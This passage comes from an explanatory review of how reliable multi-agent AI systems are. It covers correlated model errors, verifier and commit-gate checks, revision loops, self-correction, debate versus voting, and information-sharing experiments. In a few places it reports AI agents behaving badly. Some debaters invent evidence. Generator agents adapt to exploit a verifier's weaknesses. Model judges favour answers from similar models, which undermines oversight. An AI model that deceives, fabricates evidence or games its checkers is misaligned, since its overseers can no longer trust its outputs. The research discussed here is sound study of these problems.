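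To test whether shared knowledge explains this agreement, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave the models 10,000 strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each one, with no right answer. Some pairs still chose the same letter more often than chance predicts, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa accounts for how often each model chooses each letter, so a shared tendency to choose B can't explain the result. The researchers attribute the agreement to similar biases in the models' weights. The experiment doesn't identify which features of the strings affected the models' choices.

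Yes/no questions are in one respect the least favourable setting for voting, because two agents that are both wrong must give the same answer. The paper describes them as the most favourable. Wrong answers to open questions can differ from one another, which may be why self-consistency improved accuracy without an external verifier. The forecasting questions, on which all the methods scored about 50%, are also a weaker test than they seem, because voting can't supply knowledge that none of the voters has, even if their errors are perfectly independent. The results for BoolQ, the repeated wrong answers in mathematics and the stability across temperatures are better evidence that resampling a model adds little. The experiment used only open models, so it doesn't directly test the strongest commercial systems.

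### Do stronger models share more of their errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on a much larger scale, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The HELM data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the HuggingFace data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options and random choice would give 12.7%.

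Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This differs from $\rho$, which ignores whether wrong answers match. Two models could rarely fail together and still always agree when they did. Both numbers matter to an operator because $\rho$ limits how often a second model can supply the right answer, while the percentages indicate how often the two will agree on a wrong one.

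More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same accuracy difference added 5 points, and sharing a company or a base architecture each added about 7. Using a second model from another company therefore helps somewhat, but less if both models are among the best available.

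Some of this pattern may come from the questions. Accurate models get most of the easy ones right, so their remaining errors may fall on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues' figures don't separate these causes from models actually reasoning more alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so simple agreement makes good models look alike. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

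$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to all the options. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that probability would be for independent models of the same accuracy that spread their wrong answers evenly. The measure is 0 when the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and 1 when they agree completely. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

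A group of agents can be more accurate than another even if its errors are more correlated. Under the common-shock model, agents that err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 have an error floor of 6%, while agents that err 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6 have a floor of 3%. The second group is more accurate, but checking removes a smaller share of its errors.

Similarity also affects models that judge other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from a large set of models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored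 51%. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen without favouritism, because a judge that holds the same wrong belief as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer.

The models in both studies are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on 305 four-option questions without web access. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so voting often missed a correct answer, although with 15 models and four options some of those answers will have been lucky guesses.

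The 87% suggests that the problem persists in newer models, at least for recalling the law of one country. It doesn't prove that models have become more alike since 2025, because it isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which came from different questions and a different selection of models.

### Changing the model or changing the source

The three checkers in the clinical-trial example could be different models, or they could read different documents. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in a simulation where an agent proposes an action on a software system, such as restarting a job or changing the structure of a database. The action is unsafe if its conditions no longer hold, for example because somebody has revoked the approval since the agent last looked. Two verifier calls check each proposal,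 and the action goes ahead only if both approve.

For the first call, Qwen3-4B always reads the system's state through an interface that draws on the same underlying data as the agent's own view. The second call goes either to Qwen3-4B again or to a different model, Phi-4-mini, and that model reads either the same data or a separate copy with its own update schedule. The table shows how many of 849 unsafe proposals each of the four combinations approved.

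| | Second call reads the same source | Second call reads an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source while keeping the same model reduced false approvals by 40.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33 to 48), compared with 11.3 points (4 to 22) for changing the model while keeping the same source. Changing the source had a much larger effect when the shared data was out of date and the separate copy usually wasn't. In that case, a vote by two models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals if both read the shared data, and 7.3% if one read the separate copy. When every source was degraded, two models with two sources still approved 41.4%.

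Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with rule-based agents and verifiers whose individual errors were independent by design. Two different verifiers approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source and 22.8% when they didn't. The verifiers were probably more independent than any two language models would be, but this didn't solve the problem because both were reading the same outdated record.

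The sizes of these effects depend on how Zheng and colleagues built the simulation. They put the faults into the data and chose how often each source went out of date, so using a different source could correct many mistakes. In a task where most mistakes come from poor reasoning about accurate documents, using a different model could easily help more than using a different source.

### What the extra caution costs

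Zheng and colleagues also report how often each verifier rejected safe proposals on a single call. The last column below is the share of safe proposals that a verifier approves divided by the share of unsafe ones it approves. A ratio of 1 would mean that approval gives no information about whether a proposal is safe.

| Verifier and source | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected | Ratio |
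|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shared source | 75.0% | 12.1% | 1.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, shared source | 63.6% | 31.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, independent source | 37.3% | 26.5% | 2.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, independent source | 25.4% | 62.8% | 1.5 |

Phi-4-mini approves fewer unsafe proposals than Qwen3-4B from either source, but its approval is weaker evidence that a proposal is safe. It is mainly a stricter verifier, so some of the 11-point benefit from changing the model probably comes from strictness rather than a different way of reasoning. The independent source makes approval by either verifier stronger evidence of safety, so its benefit is not due to extra caution alone, though it also comes with more rejections of safe proposals.

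When Qwen3-4B was used for both sources, 45.3% of all scenarios ended with the task safely done and 14.7% with an unsafe action. Replacing the second Qwen call with Phi-4-mini lowered the unsafe share to 10.1%, but it also lowered the safely completed share to 27.5%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe action does.

Both verifiers are very small by current standards, with about four billion parameters each, and this mattered in a test on financial questions. Zheng and colleagues took 240 questions from FinQA, which requires calculations from company reports, and corrupted some of the tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, so the independent source gave no benefit. A better document doesn't help a verifier that can't work out the answer from it.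 The experiment doesn't show whether stronger verifiers would benefit more from good sources or would notice signs of old data that the small ones missed.

### Ranking the kinds of check

These results suggest ranking checks by what they add to the information that produced the original claim.

| Kind of check | What it adds | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | Another random sample | Anything the model consistently gets wrong |
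| Same model, fresh context | A reading without the first agent's reasoning | The model's own habits, and errors in a shared source |
| Another model | Partly different training | Mistakes common to many models, and errors in a shared source |
| Another source | A separate record of the facts | Errors in both records, and evidence the verifier can't interpret |
| External check | A result that no model's opinion can change | Anything the test doesn't cover |

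Asking the same model again in the same context catches occasional slips but few other errors. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, one check by Qwen3-4B let 33.2% of all scenarios end in an unsafe action. A majority vote of three checks by the same model on the same data let through 33.3%, with three times as many model calls. The small effect of temperature in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment also suggests that repeated checks add little. A few extra samples may be more useful for tasks with many possible answers, where a model's errors are more scattered.

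A fresh context removes the first agent's reasoning, which might otherwise persuade the checker. The evidence that this helps is thin. Anthropic recommends it because Claude tends to prefer its own results, but none of the experiments in this section tests the same model as a checker with and without the earlier reasoning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A fresh reader might have noticed the evidence, and Wang and colleagues list such a reader among the controls that could have addressed many of the failures. However, they didn't test one, and they relied on Claude, itself a language model, to annotate the runs. A fresh context also doesn't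 make copies of a model behave differently if they all receive the same prompt, as the 18 identical branch names show.

A different model is usually a better checker than another copy of the same model, but the improvement varies a lot. It was 11 points in Zheng and colleagues' test, though part of that came from strictness. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement will be smaller between two very accurate models than between two average ones. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Gradient Institute, recommends model judges with "meaningfully different training lineages", together with human review and rule-based checks. This is sensible, but buyers have few ways to find out how differently two commercial models were trained. Counting the errors two models share on cases with known answers is more informative than comparing the names of the companies that made them.

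The evidence that adding another source helps more than adding another model comes mainly from one simulation with two small verifiers, and the FinQA test showed the opposite. The mechanism is still plausible, because reasoning alone can't reveal that a trial enrolled 421 patients if every available document gives 412. The sources also need separate origins, since a news article and a company web page may both copy the same press release. Zheng and colleagues cite a proof by Bara that someone who sees only the checkers' reports can't tell independent confirmations from repeated reports of one original. They recommend that systems record where each piece of evidence came from and treat checks with a common origin as sharing one point of failure.

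Running the calculation as code is a much better check for an arithmetic mistake than consulting another source, which adds nothing. Operators should therefore choose a check based on where the errors probably come from, and use the ranking as a default only when they don't know.

The best evidence for external checks comes from a second experiment by Zheng and colleagues, with agents acting on a real database. One safeguard tested every condition for a safe action in the same step that made the change. It allowed no unsafe actions in 216 trials and completed 81% of the tasks safely. Two models that voted after reading shared data allowed unsafe actions in 9.3% of trials, compared with 5.6% when they had an independent source. With only twelve kinds of task, that difference is too small to be statistically reliable. Both voting arrangements completed fewer than half of the tasks safely. In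 some trials, the researchers changed the database after the verifiers had approved the action but before it took effect. None of the arrangements that relied only on verifiers could catch this change, however many sources the verifiers had read.

That safeguard worked so well because a program could test the whole definition of "safe". A version that tested only some of the conditions, and not whether the approval was still valid, let 13% of trials end in an unsafe action. Software tests can also miss faults in cases they don't cover. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had passed 200 tests, but the million further inputs exposed faults in 21 of them.

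## What happens when agents review and revise one another's work in rounds?

When a validation loop ends at the first approval, each round in which the output is still wrong gives the checker another chance to approve it by mistake. If the checker wrongly approves 25% of bad outputs, independently each time, the chance that it approves one within four such rounds is $1-0.75^4$, or about 68%.

This figure assumes that revision never fixes anything. The table instead assumes that each rejected output has some chance of being corrected, and that the checker always approves a correct one. It shows where a task with a wrong first draft stands after four rounds.

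| Chance that a revision repairs the output | Wrong output accepted | Right output accepted | Nothing accepted yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| 50% | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 90% | 27% | 73% | under 0.1% |
| 100% | 25% | 75% | 0% |

The checker approves 25% of wrong first drafts, so even perfect revision leaves those errors in the final output. If the loop has no limit on rounds, a wrong first draft leads to a wrong accepted output with probability $a/(a+r(1-a))$, where $a$ is the checker's false approval rate and $r$ is the chance that a revision fixes the error. When $a$ is 25% and $r$ is 10%, that probability is 77%. A loop with weak repair is therefore safer if it stops after a round or two and reports that it failed.

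Loops also send back right outputs by mistake, and the revision can then spoil them. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a paper about an agent for business software, puts both effects into one formula for the accuracy after a single round of checking and repair:

$$p'=p(1-fb)+(1-p)cr.$$

Suppose a share $p$ of outputs are right to begin with. The checker catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones, and revision repairs a share $r$ of those it catches. The checker also flags a share $f$ of the right ones, and revision breaks a share $b$ of those it flags. Review and revision help only if they repair more outputs than they break, which means $(1-p)cr$ must be larger than $pfb$.

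Review and revision can make an accurate agent worse, because it has few errors to fix and many right answers to break. Suppose a checker flags 75% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and revision fixes half of the wrong outputs it receives and breaks a fifth of the right ones. One round then raises an agent's accuracy from 90% to 92.0%, but lowers a better agent's from 98% to 96.8%. At these rates, revision stops helping once an agent is right about 95% of the time. The loss compounds over a long task. If all ten steps of a task must succeed, the 98% agent finishes correctly 82% of the time without revision and 72% of the time with it.

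The repair rate depends on both the agent and the feedback it receives. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) examined loops that edit diagrams written in the TikZ language and found that the same verifier could help one model and hinder another. A verifier can be good at scoring an output but bad at explaining how to improve it, so the paper recommends measuring these abilities separately, in the loop where the verifier will be used.

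### Trying again until a test passes

Some loops skip the feedback and generate new attempts until one passes. Consider a task on which each attempt is right with probability $p$, and a test that passes every right attempt and a fraction $a$ of the wrong ones. The first attempt to pass is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression, so allowing more attempts makes it more likely that one will pass without making the one that passes more likely to be right. With $a$ at 25%, the accepted attempt is right 97% of the time on an easy task, where $p$ is 90%, and 31% of the time on a hard one, where $p$ is 10%.

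*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has a basic set of unit tests and a much more thorough extended set. Each model kept trying until a program passed the basic tests and was accepted, and the researchers then used the extended tests to check whether that program was correct. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the extended tests more often than those from stronger models. As a result, several weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

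Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a faulty program that passes the check does harm. When the harm was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even with computation treated as free. To see why, suppose half of the tasks are the easy kind above and half are the hard kind. Of the outputs that pass on the first attempt, 20% are wrong. Most of the easy tasks are then finished, so 53% of the outputs that pass on the second attempt are wrong, and 67% on the third. If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt does more harm than good on average.

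For some models the error rate rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile. All the models are now old, and stronger ones would pass more of these tasks on the first attempt. The ceiling results from the test's false approvals, so it doesn't depend on the model's age.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models a verifier that a loop uses repeatedly. It gives each wrong output its own chance of being approved, since some look convincing at every reading and others almost never do. Our checker approves 25% of wrong outputs. If it sees the same wrong output four times, the chance of at least one approval is 68% when the readings are independent and 25% when each reading repeats the first. In the paper's model, the chance is 44% when the correlation between readings is 0.5.

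Feedback can make errors more likely than the calculation that assumes independence suggests. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that an agent that adapts to earlier verdicts can search for outputs that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A verifier that is reliable on isolated outputs may then accept more bad ones than its measured error rate suggests. The paper proposes a stopping rule designed to limit the chance that the first accepted output is wrong, even if the agent adapts aggressively.

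Checking one fixed output several times and taking a majority verdict is safer. If the checks are independent, a majority of three approves a wrong output only 16% of the time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a result like Condorcet's for this case, provided that the verifier accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones. The proof doesn't cover drawing new candidates until one passes. The paper adds that a language-model judge's repeated agreement with itself doesn't establish that it meets this condition.

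### Can a model correct its own work?

The simplest arrangement is for a model to review its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again, all without outside information. They used questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table shows accuracy before any review and after two rounds of review.

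| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | CommonSenseQA, before | CommonSenseQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 answered all of the roughly 1,200 to 1,300 questions in each set, but the other models answered samples of 200, so GPT-4-Turbo's losses amount to two or three questions. The large drops are harder to attribute to chance. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. On CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often sound relevant, being told to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards a different option.

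Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains earlier papers reported from self-correction came from using the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Even random guessing would score higher on a five-option test if wrong answers could be retried. On a writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the request for a revision had spelled out requirements that the original prompt left vague. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without any review, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

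The models in those experiments mostly wrote a short chain of steps and then answered. Newer reasoning models write much longer working before they answer and often go back to fix a step. Much of the review that Huang and colleagues requested in a second prompt now happens before the first answer appears, so their numbers are a poor guide to how current models behave. But the earlier formula still applies to any further review. A reasoning model's first answer contains fewer mistakes to find, so an extra round is worthwhile only if it very rarely changes right answers to wrong ones.

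In recent tests, adding a review step to less accurate models has shown little benefit. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) used program-based checks to flag doubtful answers to 1,319 questions and asked the model to try the flagged questions again. Replacing every flagged answer with the new one produced eight more correct answers overall. The best method chose between the old and new answers using metamorphic tests, which check whether an answer changes as it should when the input does. It produced 15 more correct answers, raising accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.091$). Flagging did help on a development set, where retrying flagged questions raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and retrying random ones lowered it by 2.7, but this comparison wasn't repeated on the main test.

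*Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images and check their own answers. Over five turns of feedback, average accuracy across six models fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. When the first answer was wrong, the verifier accepted a wrong answer at some point in 87.7% of cases. A verifier that approved about a third of wrong answers, independently each turn, would reach roughly that rate over five turns. The paper's improved checking method, MirageCheck, cut the rate to 42.7% and ended with higher accuracy on all five sets of questions. Most of its benefit came from approving fewer wrong answers, and repeated correction still produced no large gains.

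### Debate compared with a vote

In a typical debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, the system takes the most common answer. Comparing such a debate with a single agent therefore mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of voting.

Huang and colleagues compared debate with majority voting using the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, while a majority vote over nine separate answers solved 88.2%. The debate did better than a single answer, which scored 76.7%. But a vote over three separate answers scored 82.5%, so the debate's six additional responses improved accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

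Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Debate or Vote*. In their model, each agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five agents all start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, which raises the weights to 9 (6 + 3) and 6 (4 + 2) and leaves each agent's chance of being right at 60%.

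Each agent's belief in the right answer will move in any particular debate. If four agents are right, the weights become 10 and 5, and the belief rises to 67%. If only two are right, it falls to 53%. These movements cancel on average, so the belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. An agent's expected belief in the right answer therefore stays at 60% however many rounds follow.

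Debate can make the group's majority vote slightly less accurate. In this model, the majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time, because the agents' separate mistakes partly cancel. After one round of debate, the agents all tend toward the same answer, so their mistakes are less independent and the majority is right 67.5% of the time.

Much of the conclusion follows directly from the model's updating rule. The agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a sound proof has no more influence than a confident guess. The theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but not for some sparser networks and mixed groups. Debate should raise real agents' accuracy if they can recognise a good argument more often than they can produce one, which only an experiment can establish.

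Choi and colleagues ran that experiment with groups of five small models on seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy when all the agents could read one another's answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

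The Qwen averages depend heavily on one simple arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods were effectively tied, with the vote averaging 73.2% and two-round debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 percentage points when the arithmetic test is excluded. The arithmetic result also doesn't fit the theory very well. If debate only moved the agents toward agreement, the group should have been right about as often as a single agent, which scored 81%. After three rounds it was right 67% of the time, so something in the exchanges seems to have made the agents worse at arithmetic.

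In one variant, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Five rounds of debate among the Qwen agents then reached 82.9%, which shows that the agents found right answers during debate but didn't reliably keep them. When the researchers used the majority answer instead of the key, five rounds reached between 75% and 76%, still a little below the plain vote. In practice, a test that can confirm a right answer, such as running a program, could replace the answer key.

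### Right answers that agents give up

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) examined how individual answers change during a debate. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with one model and some mixed. Each group debated for two rounds on samples of 100 questions from CommonSenseQA, GSM8K and the general-knowledge test MMLU, with five repetitions.

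Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. Accuracy fell for all ten groups on CommonSenseQA but rose for six of the ten on GSM8K. Many of these changes are small relative to the standard errors, which run up to about four points. But on MMLU, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 43.6% for two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, and from 40.0% to 28.0% for one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, a net loss of 12 correct answers on 100 questions.

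Wynn and colleagues tracked every change of answer and found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This could happen even if agents don't prefer bad arguments, because when most agents start with the right answer, more of them can be misled than corrected. If 80 out of 100 agents start with the right answer, and debate misleads 10% of them and corrects 30% of the others, eight right answers are lost and six wrong ones are corrected. But on the harder tests, the weaker groups started with more wrong answers than right ones and still became less accurate, so the starting proportions can't be the whole explanation.

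An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and harmful changes became more common in the second round. Giving up an answer that nobody else shares is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the question, since a lone dissenter is usually wrong. But it means the group loses right answers in the cases where discussion could improve on a vote by letting one agent persuade the rest.

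### When discussion does help

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, report the strongest case for debate among these studies. They had pairs of different models look for mistakes in another model's answers. The models in a pair often missed different mistakes. A judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task.

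They compared three ways to try to get that gain. In competitive debate, each agent defended an assigned position before a judge, and some agents invented evidence or made overconfident claims. Four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than their stronger agent. The score combines how many mistakes a system finds with how often its alarms are right, and gives more weight to finding mistakes. When the agents instead tried to reach a consensus, the pair scored close to the average of its two agents, because the stronger agent often dropped a correct objection to agree with the weaker agent.

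In ColMAD, the researchers' own protocol, the agents are told to add whatever the other has missed, admit the other's good points and state how confident they are. A separate judge then decides from the whole transcript, including any remaining disagreements. ColMAD was the only one of the protocols that scored higher on average than the stronger single agent, and it also beat self-consistency and voting with the same number of tokens. For at least one pair of agents, though, it only matched the stronger one.

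This result is an exception to the finding that most of the gain comes from voting, and it has two plausible causes. The agents were different models with partly different blind spots, whereas most of Choi and colleagues' debates used copies of one model. ColMAD also makes the agents quote the text they rely on and checks that each quotation matches exactly. This small external check blocks the invented evidence that ruined the competitive debates. Choi and colleagues also saw some benefit from variety. On medical questions, agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist reached 84.2% after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On GSM8K, however, a similar mixture of roles did far worse in debate than in a vote.

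Chen and colleagues also analyse competitive debate as a game. If an agent cares only about winning, there is always an equilibrium in which its messages give the judge no information, so competition alone does not guarantee improvement. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that Khan et al. and Kenton et al. found settings in which competing debaters did help a judge find the truth.

### Whom should an agent believe?

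In most of these experiments, all the agents see the same question and facts. But agents in a swarm often know different things, because each has read different files or searched different sites. A vote then leaves most of the group's knowledge unused, and the agents can combine it only through discussion. Two experiments in Anthropic's August 2026 report test how well Claude models do this.

The first gave one agent, the listener, a series of 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The listener couldn't observe the routes and relied on reports from four scripted scouts. These reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. When the scout lied more often, routing accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near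 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a listener that knew which scout to ignore.

The other experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of Alice, and each also knows one point in favour of Bob that nobody else has. Every agent sees two points for Alice and one for Bob, so without discussion they would all vote for Alice. But the group as a whole has four points for Bob, which makes him the better choice if the points count equally. The agents can discover this only by telling one another what they know and taking what they hear seriously.

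Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, with choices about hiring, investment and property. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the evidence they shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent that held all the facts nearly always chose correctly, so the models could reason from the facts once they had them. The groups failed because agents didn't mention what they alone knew, or didn't press it when the others seemed to agree on a different answer.

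More suspicion would help the listener, which errs by believing a scout whose reports conflict with the others', but it would hurt the hiring group. Each point in favour of Bob comes from only one agent and no other agent can confirm it, so an agent that discounts unsupported claims will discount all four points and choose Alice. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can fix both problems.

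An agent could use a difference between the two cases: the lying scout's reports contradict what others have seen, while the points for Bob only lack support from agents who could not have known them. A contradiction is a good reason to doubt a source, but a lack of support is a reason for doubt only if the others would have noticed the fact had it been true. To tell these apart, an agent needs a record of who saw which evidence, which a list of final answers doesn't include. If the agent can open the source behind a claim, it doesn't have to judge the other agent's honesty.

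The AI Village shows what can happen when no agent checks a claim the group has accepted. In this public experiment run by AI Digest, agents built on various companies' models pursue shared goals, each with its own computer and access to a group chat. AI Digest reports that the agents came to treat a contact list of 93 people as real, although no such list existed. They could have settled the matter by asking for the file, but not by discussing it further. This single case doesn't show how often groups of agents agree on something imaginary. Agents do sometimes recheck what their group has accepted. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents, published in September 2026, some agents rechecked accepted proofs and reported the invalid ones.

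## What has been measured when agents are added?

Adding agents to a system usually changes more than the number of checks. A larger group may also make more attempts, use more tokens or divide the work differently, and each of these can change the result even if no agent catches another's mistake. Some researchers measure reliability by recording how often the final output is wrong, while others measure how well a group picks the best of several answers or how many software bugs it finds.

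### Three models reading the same page

Tunctürk and colleagues studied a pipeline that takes a chemical substance and returns the hazard codes that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. They tested the step in which a model reads images of the agency's web page, saved in August 2026, and reports the codes. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B each read the pages of nine substances ten times. A majority vote kept every code that at least two of the three reported. An answer counted as right only if the whole set of codes matched the agency's record, so the test measures reliability directly.

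No model failed on the two substances with a single code. On the seven substances with several codes, the models differed widely.

| | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Vote of all three | 1 of 70 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, but GPT-5-mini alone did at least as well as the vote. Over a mixture of easy and hard substances, Tunctürk and colleagues estimate a failure rate between 0.05% and 3.6% for GPT-5-mini and between 1.2% and 5.0% for the vote, depending on their statistical assumptions. When they counted substances instead of readings, the ranges were too wide to distinguish the two.

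The 36 corrected answers are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only four pages. Qwen misread three pages all ten times, and Gemini's seven failures were all on one other page. Gemini's failed answers contained no codes at all, and each of Qwen's left out one code. If Gemini's difficult page had been one of Qwen's three, both models would have omitted the same code, and the vote would have failed about seven more times. If each model's difficult pages were a random selection from the seven pages, the chance of no overlap was 4 in 7.

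The vote's only failure came from the way it combined the answers. A server error removed one of Gemini's answers for acetone, so the vote could keep a code only if both remaining models reported it, and Qwen left one out. Tunctürk and colleagues' calculation assumes that the combining step fails 5% of the time, and the acetone case shows one way such a step can fail.

Voting is most useful here to an operator who doesn't know which model is best. A model chosen at random from the three would have failed on about 18% of the harder readings. But the test that showed the benefit of voting also showed that GPT-5-mini was the best of the three, and using it alone takes one call instead of three. The test covered only nine substances, so there isn't much evidence for either choice.

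### More verifiers for each answer

*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) varied the number of verifiers while keeping the number of answers fixed. For each question, a model wrote 16 candidate answers. Each verifier approved or rejected every candidate, and the system returned the one with the most approvals.

Each of the 20 verifiers was a model, either Gemini-1.5-Flash or GPT-4o-mini, given a particular instruction, such as to go through the mathematics step by step. For each kind of question, Lifshitz and colleagues kept the verifiers that worked best on a separate set of practice questions. They then measured accuracy for every possible selection of one verifier, two verifiers and so on, and averaged the results for each number of verifiers.

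In most cases, accuracy rose as verifiers were added, though later ones sometimes contributed less. The full set raised accuracy over a single answer by up to 10 percentage points for large models and up to 20 for small ones. In some cases accuracy fell at first and then rose. One of the paper's examples suggests a possible reason. A verifier told to check unit conversions approved a wrong solution to a problem that contained no units, because it found no conversion mistakes. Such a verifier helps little in choosing between candidate solutions, and when there are only one or two verifiers, there may be no other that can compensate.

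Some of the gain comes from having 16 answers to choose from, so a majority vote over the same 16 answers, with no verifiers, is a better comparison than a single answer. The table shows both comparisons for the two strongest models.

| Questions | Gemini-1.5-Pro, one answer | Vote of 16 | Verifiers | GPT-4o, one answer | Vote of 16 | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.7% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 68.3% | 77.3% | 76.3% |
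| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.0% | 71.7% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 76.3% | 75.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 45.0% | 45.0% | 49.0% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |

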